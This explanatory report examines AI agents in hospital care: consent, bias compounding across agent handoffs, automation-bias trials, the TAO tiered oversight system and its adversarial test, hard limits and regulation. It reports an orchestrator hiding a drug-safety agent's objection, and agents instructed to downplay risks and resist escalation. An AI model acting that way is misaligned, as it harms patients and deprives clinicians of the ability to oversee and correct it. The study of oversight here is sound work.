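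Whether a patient can refuse an AI agent depends on what the agent does. She can avoid a scheduling agent if the hospital keeps a staffed phone line, and she can ask the doctor to write a treatment plan without the planning agent. Refusing an agent that summarizes every patient's record is much harder, because other agents and staff rely on its summaries. A hospital that has no manual alternative shouldn't offer a choice it can't provide. It could instead explain that the agent is part of its normal service and let the patient ask a person to check the result. Even where an alternative exists, a patient isn't very free to refuse if doing so means waiting three extra weeks.

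Patients should be able to reach a person before any serious or irreversible treatment, when they dispute a fact in their record, and after any suspected harm. Ranisch and Salloch want developers to identify the points where patients can make a meaningful choice, and to find suitable methods for children, people who can't decide for themselves and people who struggle with medical information. An "ask a human" button would be little help to a patient who is unconscious or doesn't know that an agent has made a decision.

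### How unequal treatment can grow

The potassium error would also be more likely for some patients than others. If the laboratory agent reads digital results well but scanned ones badly, patients from small clinics that still send scanned results will face more mistakes, even though nobody intended to treat them differently.

Handoffs between agents can widen a difference in accuracy between groups of patients. Suppose three agents work in sequence, and each is right 95% of the time for patients with digital records but 90% for patients with scans. If errors are independent, all three steps are right for about 86% of patients with digital records (0.95³) and 73% of patients with scans (0.90³). The gap grows from 5 percentage points to almost 13. It would stay at 5 if the errors at every step affected the same patients, and it could shrink if a later agent went back to the original scan.

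As with changes in the mix of patients, an overall average could hide the gap. If only one patient in ten has scanned records, the whole chain is right for about 84% of all patients, close to the 86% for patients with digital records. The hospital's separate counts for each group should therefore cover every handoff as well as the final result.

For its measured example, the review *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* cites two dermatology studies, from 2022 and 2024, in which AI for analyzing skin images performed worse on underrepresented skin tones. Both studies tested individual models, so they are evidence of unequal performance at one step but not of a gap that widens as one agent passes results to another. If a skin-image agent passed its results to a triage agent, a missed melanoma could also delay the patient's appointment, and the triage agent might receive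 no indication that the image result was less reliable for that patient.

### Could agents change medical morality?

Ranisch and Salloch ask whether agents could change moral rules, not just whether they will break existing ones. Earlier technologies such as mechanical ventilation and organ transplantation changed how people understood death and doctors' responsibilities. Their preprint explores plausible changes in three areas before agent networks are common, and they don't claim to predict what will happen.

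If agents became better than doctors at diagnosis, a doctor who didn't use them might seem negligent. Doctors would also have to supervise agents much as they supervise junior colleagues, and patients might have to choose between conflicting advice from a doctor and a network of agents. Patients might have to give up some privacy to benefit from agents at all.

The relationship between doctor and patient could expand to include several agents, some run by the hospital and others by an insurer. An orchestrator might settle conflicts between these agents without the patient noticing. The doctor's job could shift toward explaining and vouching for a plan the agents produced.

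The third area is perception. If agents constantly collected data from phones and watches, people might come to see ordinary life as something to monitor and optimize for health. Patients who find an agent more empathetic than a busy doctor might value human contact less, and doctors could lose some of their authority over treatment.

Ranisch and Salloch argue that if the purpose of medicine is to restore and protect health, a new arrangement that does this equally well or better could be acceptable.

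There are good reasons for doubt. Ranisch and Salloch themselves cite work suggesting that AI won't fundamentally alter the doctor-patient relationship, and they acknowledge that a vulnerable person still seeks help from an expert. Giubilini points out that very few AI tools have moved from research into clinical practice. He leaves open whether healthcare will need a new ethics, and he thinks debates about AI can clarify what doctors already owe their patients. Familiar principles are enough to conclude that the doctor in the potassium case should have seen the objection and that the patient deserves to be told the truth.

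The prediction about decisions has the most early support. If jurors judge doctors more harshly for rejecting correct AI advice, expectations of doctors may already be changing, though the research on jurors concerns AI in general, not agent networks. Testing the predictions about empathy and authority would require studies that follow the same patients and doctors before and after a hospital introduces agents.

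### Two reviews of the ethical risks

Two reviews from 2026 collect much of this literature. They overlap considerably but searched for different things.

| | Xie and colleagues | *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Narrative review | Systematic review |
| Subject | Multi-agent and agentic AI in healthcare | Medical AI agents and closely related tools |
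| Period searched | January 2022 to December 2025 | January 2020 to June 2025 |
| Languages | English | English and Chinese |
| Sources included | 21, of which 8 are reviews | 58, of which 12 evaluate agentic systems |
| Result | Seven ethical challenges | Eight risk themes and six separate cases |

Both reviews identify unclear accountability, privacy, weak consent and opaque decisions as major concerns, and warn that errors can spread from one agent to the next. Xie and colleagues give more attention than the systematic review to clinicians' dependence on AI and to the loss of details about individual patients. They mention bias but don't make fairness one of their seven challenges. In the systematic review, bias and fairness appear in 19 of the 58 sources and unequal access in 9.

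Safety and reliability is the most common theme in the systematic review, with 41 sources, followed by accountability and liability with 22. Only 4 sources discuss human oversight as a theme, although Xie and colleagues treat its erosion as one of the main challenges. These counts measure how often researchers wrote about a risk, not how often it harms patients.

Little of the evidence comes from multi-agent systems in routine care. The 12 agentic sources in the systematic review include a simulated hospital. None of the review's six cases involves a fully autonomous medical agent; they include a sepsis prediction model, a symptom-checking chatbot and a dispute over sharing patients' data. Xie and colleagues also draw on research about surgical robots and mental-health chatbots. The two reviews' agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both rely heavily on papers about what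 might go wrong, and more than a third of the sources in Xie and colleagues' review are themselves reviews.

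## Can people or other agents catch errors in time?

People can catch many of an agent's errors, but only if they check before the harm happens and have enough time and information to disagree. Checking every action takes hours, and reviewers still miss some mistakes. Supervising agents can check far more actions, but they may make the same mistakes as the agents they supervise. The evidence comes mostly from benchmarks and experiments with written cases, so it doesn't measure how many patients supervision protects.

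### Before, during or after an action

A hospital can require approval before each action, have someone with the power to intervene monitor the system as it runs, or review actions afterwards. The choice depends on how fast an action takes effect and whether staff can undo it, as in these invented examples.

| Agent's action | Takes effect | Can staff undo it? | Suitable supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
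| Starting an intravenous drug | Within minutes | Often not | Approval before the action |
| Emailing a diagnosis to a patient | At once | No | Approval before the action |
| Changing the order of the queue for scans | Over several hours | Yes, until a patient has waited too long | Monitoring with power to intervene |
| Sending an IT ticket to a support team | Within minutes | Yes | Review of a sample afterwards |

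Monitoring works only if a person can notice a problem and act before it does harm. If an agent cancels a 6 a.m. blood test at 3 a.m., a nurse who checks the list of changes at 5 can restore the test, but by 7 it will be late. A hospital can sometimes give staff more time to step in by delaying an action. For example, if an email waits in an outbox for ten minutes, staff can stop it before it is sent. Reviewing an error afterwards is too late to protect the patient it affected, but it can reveal a fault that would harm later patients.

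Hospitals already have clinicians approve some AI-written text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent.

Careful review can remove many errors, but it takes time. *For the record*, a review of AI for clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

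### Six hundred actions in one shift

Suppose a hospital's agents take 600 actions in a shift and 2% of them, or 12, are wrong. A reviewer spends 30 seconds on each action and catches 60% of the errors. Checking all 600 actions takes her five hours, and she still misses about five of the 12 errors.

She could instead check a random 10% in half an hour, but the sample would contain only about one error on average. In almost half of all shifts, she would find none (0.94¹² ≈ 0.48). She would do better to spend the half hour checking risky actions, such as changes to drugs and test orders, if those contain a large share of the errors.

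| What she checks | Time | Errors among the checked actions | Errors caught | Errors missed in the whole shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 actions | 5 hours | 12 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| A random 60 | 30 minutes | 1.2 | 0.7 | 11.3 |
| The 60 riskiest, if they contain half the errors | 30 minutes | 6 | 3.6 | 8.4 |

A random sample is still useful for estimating how often the system makes errors. Over 30 shifts, the reviewer would check 1,800 actions containing about 36 errors and find about 22 of them. The hospital would measure an error rate of 1.2% instead of the true 2%, unless it corrected for the errors she misses. It could estimate how many she misses by having her check a practice set with known errors added.

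Her 60% catch rate may also fall as the agents improve. If they made one error per 200 actions instead of one per 50, full review would still take five hours, but she would see errors less often. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors without noticing them.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to take an action because the software did not prompt one. Reviewers are more likely to skip checks when their mental load is high, according to earlier research described in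 *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) described the protocol for a randomized trial of automation bias among doctors using a language model. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and checking its output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

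*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 8 to 20. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

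The trial is good evidence that training and free choice don't fully protect doctors from wrong advice. But it doesn't isolate the harm of following that advice, because no group worked without AI. Doctors in the group given flawed advice also didn't get correct advice for three cases, which could explain part of the gap between the groups. The AI was also wrong in half the cases, far more often than a hospital would accept from a working system.

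In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, then showed them the answer and sources from CORA, an agent that searches medical literature. The doctors judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own, which let the researchers see when doctors changed a correct answer.

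Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, and the doctor gave up the correct answer in 17 of them. The outcome was closely linked to how the doctor judged the sources:

- If no source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions.
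- If at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23.

These groups are small, and the researchers didn't assign doctors to them at random. A doctor who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to think the source supported it. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a citation as proof that somebody has checked the answer.

Some studies report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they count all decisions, including those where the AI was right. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting wrong AI advice harmed pathologists' assessments in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so those 12 cases were 10% of its errors. In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026),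 experts replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments, about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The AI in both studies analyzed tissue images, so the rates may differ for language models.

Experience reduces the errors people make when AI suggestions are wrong, but doesn't eliminate them. Sánchez describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

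Doctors can also fail to use good advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues updated their study in 2026 with a randomized trial of 101 US doctors, who wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests to specialists. The doctors did better with access to GPT-5.4 than without AI, but they often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had made, and they scored lower than many AI systems alone. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI, whether it gave the first or second opinion, but weren't clearly better than the AI alone. Hospitals therefore can't improve review just by telling staff to distrust agents, because staff need a way to tell good advice from bad.

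### What a reviewer needs to see

In the potassium case described earlier, the doctor could have noticed the true value of 5.9 in seconds if the screen had shown the scanned test result beside the wrong value of 3.9. Making output easy to check matters because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people are more likely to defer to AI when its output is harder to verify.

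Source evidence should be the exact passage, measurement or image behind a claim, with a link to the full record. A persuasive explanation of the claim is a poor substitute for that evidence. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians whose accuracy at diagnosis fell by 11.3 percentage points when they used an AI with a systematic bias. Giving them explanations based on the images made no significant difference to that loss.

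The reviewer also needs to see dissent, such as the drug-safety agent's hidden objection in the potassium case. Changes in an agent's recommendation between rounds can expose a problem too. If an agent first recommends admission and then agrees to send the patient home, the screen should show what new evidence caused the change. If there was none, the reviewer has good reason to look at the case herself.

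Showing uncertainty can help too. In a second randomized trial (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, yellow or green light with a numerical rating averaged across three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9.

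This is encouraging, but the trial tested the general accuracy figure and the warning light together, so it can't show which one helped. The researchers had also planted the errors. Three models may recognize a planted error more easily than a mistake they would all make, and a green light on a shared mistake could make the doctor more confident in it.

A reviewer can read every line of a plan without noticing what is missing. In the study by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, omissions such as failing to recommend an important test accounted for more than 80% of severe AI errors. To make omissions easier to notice, the display could list each of the patient's active problems beside the planned action and leave a visible blank where no action is planned.

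Even a good display doesn't help if the reviewer lacks the time to read it or the authority to stop the action. *From model failure to system harm* describes recent arguments that a clinician's presence isn't enough without the knowledge, attention, authority and opportunity to intervene.

### Tiered Agentic Oversight

Other agents could do part of the checking. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, designed a system called TAO in which agents review one another's assessments in up to three tiers, much as a nurse might refer a difficult case to a doctor and then a specialist. It works as follows:

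1. A recruiting agent reads the case and lists the kinds of expertise it requires, such as pharmacy or medical ethics.
2. A routing agent identifies the risks and assigns each specialist agent to a tier. Tier 1 does the initial screening, tier 2 reviews the case in more depth, and tier 3 handles the most complex or critical questions. The tiers have at most three, two and one agents.
3. Starting at the lowest tier, each agent gives a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score from 0 to 1, its reasons, and a yes-or-no recommendation on moving the case up. Agents in the same tier can discuss it for up to three turns.
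4. One "yes", or a joint decision by the tier, triggers a move to the next tier. Agents there can accept the case or return it with feedback.
5. A final agent reads all the opinions and discussions, then decides the risk level and recommendation.

In one example, a doctor asks for a short text message apologizing to a 21-year-old dialysis patient for prescribing the wrong drug. A pharmacist agent in tier 1 escalates the case because her kidney failure and heart condition make a drug error especially dangerous. Tier 2 passes it to tier 3, and the final agent recommends investigating the mistake immediately. A chatbot that just followed the instruction might have written only the apology.

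The system can also call a person. It did so mainly when it rated the risk as high or critical, and the agent making the final assessment was typically more confident in these cases than in those where the system didn't ask for help. Calling someone based on risk as well as doubt makes sense, because a confident agent can still be wrong about a dangerous drug. But the agents rate the risk themselves, so if they all read 5.9 as 3.9, they may rate the prescription as low risk and call nobody. The routing agent also fixes the team at the start, so the system can't add another specialist when a case turns out to be harder than it looked.

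### How well TAO performed

Kim and colleagues compared TAO with ten other methods on five benchmarks. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where higher scores are better:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Single model, no examples | Best other method | TAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | Responses to unethical medical requests, scored from 1 to 5 | 4.42 | 4.81 | 4.85 |
| Red teaming | Appropriate answers to difficult medical prompts | 48.5% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
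| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 90.8% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Medical Triage | Choosing the action that fits a given ethical principle | 53.2% | 57.1% | 62.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Resisting harmful requests that combine text and images | 84.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% |

The gains over the best other method are small. On at least four of the five benchmarks, the published margins of variation overlap. With two other models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3, a single-agent method scored higher than TAO on MedSafetyBench. (The paper describes that score as a measure of harmfulness, where lower is better, but ranks higher scores as better in its results.)

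A more basic limitation is that TAO mostly answered the benchmark questions itself. It didn't supervise separate agents that were changing orders or booking scans, so the results don't show how many wrong actions it would stop in a hospital.

The researchers also tested the system with parts removed or rearranged. Safety scores fell most when they removed all the tier 1 agents and least when they removed the tier 3 agent. Putting the strongest models in the lowest tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere. This is plausible because a dangerous case that tier 1 wrongly clears never reaches the higher tiers. A hospital that saves money by using its weakest model for the first check may therefore lose much of the safety benefit.

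In another test, the researchers instructed some agents to downplay risks and resist escalation. TAO's scores fell as the number of these agents grew, but stayed above those of two other multi-agent systems, MedAgents and MDAgents.

The clinician evaluation was much smaller. Six doctors made their own decisions on 20 triage scenarios, then reviewed TAO's reasoning and recommendations. TAO was right in 8 scenarios (40%) without the doctors' feedback and 12 (60%) with it, while the doctors' own decisions averaged 51.8%. Their feedback corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong. If feedback were equally likely to help or harm, all four changes would go in the same direction one time in eight, so the improvement could be due to chance.

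The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case needed human oversight (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed poorly on whether the output was appropriate (0.26) and not at all on how confident they were that TAO had handled the main safety risks (−0.10). The evaluation is modest evidence that doctors can correct a team of supervising agents. It is weaker evidence for letting the agents work alone, because before receiving feedback the agents were right less often than the average doctor.

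### Can agents supervise agents?

The best argument for agent supervisors is scale. In the shift with 600 actions, suppose a supervising agent flags 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct actions. It would produce about 39 alerts, about 10 of them for real errors. If a nurse spends two minutes on each alert and recognizes 90% of the real errors, she catches almost nine errors in 78 minutes, compared with about seven in five hours when she checked every action herself.

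The advantage depends on the supervisor making different mistakes from the agents it checks. If it makes many of the same mistakes, it might flag only 40% of the errors, and the nurse would then catch about four. She would still receive about 34 alerts, because most alerts are false alarms, so she could hardly tell from the number of alerts that the supervisor had become much worse.

The research on correlated errors suggests that running the supervisor on a different model may help but doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested teams in which AI models reviewed or combined one another's advice. Teams with models from different companies did better than one company's models reviewing their own work, but the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. Some combinations did worse than the best model alone.

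Even if the supervisor catches more errors, its false alarms can make staff less likely to act on correct alerts. In the example, three of every four alerts are false, so a nurse may start dismissing them quickly. If she then recognizes only half of the real errors instead of 90%, she catches about five, fewer than with full review. The MedAgentAudit auditor also raised many false alarms, and Kim and colleagues list alert fatigue among the questions they still need to study. Before relying on a supervising agent, a hospital should measure how many errors it misses, how many false alarms it raises, and how staff respond to its alerts.

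### Hard limits

Some dangers can be prevented without another agent's judgement. With a dose ceiling, the prescribing or pharmacy software blocks any dose above a set amount, however convincing an agent's reasons are. The rule against thalidomide in pregnancy suggested earlier works the same way. Staff can test the ceiling by entering doses just below and just above it.

But a rule protects only against what it checks. In the earlier example of the changed vial, an agent ordered the correct 100-milligram dose but calculated a volume that contained 200 milligrams. A 150-milligram limit on the ordered dose would not have caught the error. The software would have to calculate the dose from the volume and the concentration of the vial in use. Similarly, a rule against giving spironolactone to patients with high potassium would have failed in the potassium case if it relied on the misread value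 of 3.9.

Kim and colleagues argue that simple, fixed rules are a poor fit for changing clinical conditions, and that generic checks handle patient-specific risks poorly, such as conditions that affect dosage. This is a fair objection to using rules alone. A dose below the general ceiling may still be dangerous for someone with failing kidneys, and a patient with an unusual disease may need a much higher one. An agent or a pharmacist can consider those details. The ceiling can still block extreme doses unless a clinician, not the agent, approves an exception.

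Hard limits can also restrict how much an agent does before someone notices a fault. Suppose a scheduling agent starts canceling ten appointments a minute by mistake, and staff take half an hour to stop it. Without a limit, 300 patients lose their appointments. If the scheduling system allows each agent only 20 cancellations an hour, at most 20 patients do. The hospital can set this limit without predicting why the agent might fail, but the limit has to be in software that the agent can't change.

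## What do current laws and regulators require?

Three kinds of law apply to a hospital's AI agents in the United States and the European Union. Device law covers software with a medical purpose and mainly binds the company that makes it. Hospital rules cover how a hospital delivers care, with or without AI. Privacy law covers patients' data and binds both the hospital and its vendors. An agent that only handles paperwork is usually exempt from device law but still subject to the other two. The hardest case is a system that a hospital assembles from several vendors' agents, because regulators mostly review products one at a time.

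This section describes legal and regulatory requirements as of November 2026. It draws on official texts and legal commentary, which show what duties exist but not how well hospitals and companies meet them.

### When software is a medical device in the United States

Under US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed five categories of software from this definition. They include software for administrative tasks, such as billing and scheduling, and some clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians make decisions about a patient's care.

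The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains the second exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it reissued on January 29. Decision support escapes device law only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
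3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The first two criteria can distinguish between agents that seem to do similar work. Software that turns a blood analyzer's chemical signal into a potassium level is a device, but software that uses the finished potassium result from the health record may not be. Likewise, an agent that measures a nodule on a CT scan is a device, while one that matches a radiologist's written report to clinical guidelines may not be.

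The fourth criterion excludes urgent decisions because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasons. FDA therefore treats an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device, and the earlier seven-agent sepsis system would very likely be one. At a public meeting in March (*FDA's Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance (2026)*), officials said that urgency increases automation bias, though the earlier pathology experiment did not find that time pressure made people follow wrong advice more often.

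The January guidance also relaxed FDA's approach to software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list. Such software fails the third criterion, but FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An example is software that suggests one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. This is an enforcement policy, so FDA could withdraw it without a new law.

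Software built on a language model can qualify for the exclusion. Officials said at the March meeting that it may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review its reasons. FDA recommends that the developer describe how it tested the software and on what data, and that the software show the user any missing or unexpected inputs. A multi-agent system that shows only a merged conclusion would have trouble meeting the fourth criterion. In the potassium case, the doctor could not review an objection that the orchestrator had removed.

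The exclusion for some software that advises health professionals does not cover advice to patients or their relatives. If an agent advises them, FDA considers that function a device, though it chooses not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk software.

### Updates after authorization

A manufacturer usually needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022, it can ask FDA to authorize specific changes in advance. The plan has three parts:

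- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results an update must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

Suppose a company sells an agent that detects bleeding on brain scans. Its plan might allow the company to retrain the agent on images from new scanners, as long as each version still finds at least 90% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test cases. The company could then release a version that finds 93% without another submission, but not one that finds 88%. It also could not use the plan to add tumor detection, because that would be a new intended use.

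The plan covers only the manufacturer's planned changes, so it doesn't apply if a hospital rewrites the agent's instructions or connects it to another product. The manufacturer also has a reason to control which language model its product runs on, because the plan may not cover a replacement.

FDA is considering whether to let model developers file information about their models with the agency so that device makers can refer to it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorize the model for any device use, and that the device's sponsor would still have to show that the device is safe and effective.

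### Device law and the AI Act in Europe

How the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies to software also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher. The manufacturer then needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that checks devices before they go on sale.

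The AI Act adds duties to those in device law for "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026) summarize the resulting duties in *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms*, including risk management throughout the product's life, controls on data quality, technical documentation, logging, and monitoring after sale. All three work for a company that designs hospital AI platforms and so have a commercial interest in strict compliance, but the Act itself imposes these duties. The manufacturer can combine the paperwork for the AI Act and device law and have one notified body assess compliance with both.

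The Act also lists some uses as high-risk whether or not the software is a medical device, including triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. The Omnibus did not postpone the Medical Device Regulation, so a hospital buying a diagnostic agent today should still expect it to have a certificate under that regulation.

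The relationship between the AI Act and EU medical device law could change before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk duties would not apply directly. Manufacturers would then have to meet those AI requirements only if the EU added them to device law. This proposal is separate from the Omnibus's new dates, so manufacturers need to track both.

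### The hospital's use of agents

US hospitals have their own duties, but no single law covers their use of AI. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes federal oversight as fragmented. Depending on what a tool does, it may fall under the office that enforces health privacy and nondiscrimination rules, the office that certifies health record software, or the FDA. Many administrative and documentation tools are outside the FDA's authority, and some are not covered by any federal regulation of AI tools. States are also adding laws, including those on coverage decisions discussed earlier.

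General hospital rules fill part of this gap. To receive Medicare payments, a hospital must meet the program's Conditions of Participation, which require it to track and improve the safety of its care. They also require a registered nurse, social worker or other qualified person to develop a patient's discharge plan or supervise its development. This requirement still applies when an AI agent writes the plan.

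Accreditors also supervise hospitals. The Joint Commission, which inspects and accredits many US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in 2025. The guidance covers topics such as governance, privacy, monitoring, staff training and the reporting of safety problems. A hospital would not lose its accreditation just for ignoring it. Its definition of a safety event is useful for agents because, as Joyce and colleagues report, it includes unsafe recommendations, worsening performance and near misses as well as injuries.

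Reporting rules work only if someone notices that AI was involved. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients often report safety problems first but rarely see the AI tools used in their care. Frequent software updates make the cause harder to find. The researchers recommend that each hospital keep a searchable inventory of its clinical AI tools, name a person accountable for each one, and flag possible AI involvement in its ordinary incident reports. These recommendations come from a workshop and interviews and are not legal requirements. The researchers also found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI.

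The EU's AI Act sets more explicit duties for hospitals, which it calls deployers. A hospital using a high-risk system must follow the manufacturer's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. For agents that are medical devices, these duties apply from the same postponed date.

Hospital staff may find the rules uneven. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, participants said that an institution must notify the Medical Products Agency before a prospective evaluation of AI, but not before buying an AI tool and using it on patients. They saw this as a loophole for poorly tested tools. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a manufacturer must meet device law before selling a medical device, while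 an evaluation may involve an unapproved product. But the participants were right that a product's approval doesn't show that it works in their hospital.

### Patient data

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to a hospital's agents whether or not they are medical devices. Its Security Rule requires hospitals, and vendors that handle patient data on their behalf, to analyze risks, control access, keep audit logs and protect data in transit, as Dhar and colleagues summarize. These vendors must also sign contracts that restrict what they do with the data.

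HIPAA lets a hospital use patient data for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking for consent each time. A scheduling agent therefore doesn't need a patient's permission to see her appointments. For most purposes other than treatment, though, the hospital must limit access to the minimum necessary, so the same agent shouldn't be able to read her psychiatric notes. This limit is hard to enforce if the agent works under a doctor's login.

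In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. A hospital needs explicit consent or another specific legal basis to use it, must limit that use to a stated purpose, and must collect no more than it needs. Patients can also have inaccurate data corrected, and the hospital must normally pass the correction on to anyone who received the data. This right would help the patient in the earlier example whose possible heart failure was recorded as a diagnosis.

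Another law, the European Health Data Space, will make it easier to exchange health data for care and research. Its rules take effect in stages between 2027 and 2031, according to *Legal implications of agentic AI in healthcare*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields.

### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The UK has no general AI act and relies on existing regulators for each sector. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates software with a medical purpose as a device, and British data protection law remains close to the GDPR. The health service in England has two linked safety standards for health software. One requires the manufacturer to assess the risks of its product, and the other requires the hospital to assess the risks of using that product in its own setting. The second standard is especially relevant to agents because it covers the system the hospital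 actually runs.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for AI agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organizations to limit the tools and data each agent can access, decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, test agents before use and monitor them afterwards. The framework is voluntary and covers every industry, so a hospital would still have to decide, for example, which drug orders need a person's approval.

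### Three systems under the rules

A hospital could run three agent systems that fall under very different legal requirements. In this hypothetical case, a scheduling agent books, moves and cancels appointments. A discharge team has separate agents to draft the summary, propose follow-up care, book that care and message the patient. A diagnostic panel combines scan-reading, laboratory and record-searching agents from three vendors, and an orchestrator merges their findings.

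| System | US device law | EU device law and AI Act | Who holds the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling agent | Outside it, as administrative support | Normally not a device or high-risk, but patients must know they are dealing with AI | Hospital for safe use and privacy; vendor for protecting the data it handles |
| Discharge team | Depends on each agent's function | Probably a device, and later high-risk, if it recommends treatment | Vendor for any device functions; hospital for the discharge plan |
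| Diagnostic panel | A device, at least for reading scans | A device, and later high-risk if a notified body must assess it | Each vendor for its own product; whoever combines them for the whole |

**The scheduling agent** is subject to the fewest legal requirements as long as it only handles appointments. If the vendor adds a function that ranks patients by their symptoms, the hospital can no longer rely on the administrative exclusion. In the EU, the new function would count as a listed high-risk use if it triaged emergency patients. A small software update could therefore change the agent's legal category, even if staff still thought of it as a booking tool.

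**The discharge team** shows why FDA looks at functions and not just products. Its guidance lists discharge papers as an example of output that meets the third criterion, so the drafting agent could stay outside device law if it meets the other three. The follow-up agent could too, if it gives a clinician a list of options and the reasons for each. The messaging agent does administrative work when it reminds a patient of an appointment, but if it tells her to stop taking a drug, it is giving a treatment recommendation to a patient. FDA can assess that function as a device even though the rest of the product is not one. A vendor could avoid this by having a nurse approve and send the advice, but only if the nurse has time for a real review.

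**The diagnostic panel** is subject to the most demanding requirements, and it is also the system for which responsibility is least clear. The scan-reading agent is a medical device in both jurisdictions, so its vendor must show that it works for its stated purpose. That evidence doesn't cover the panel's merged diagnosis. An integrator that sells the panel as a diagnostic product is its manufacturer and must provide evidence for the whole system.

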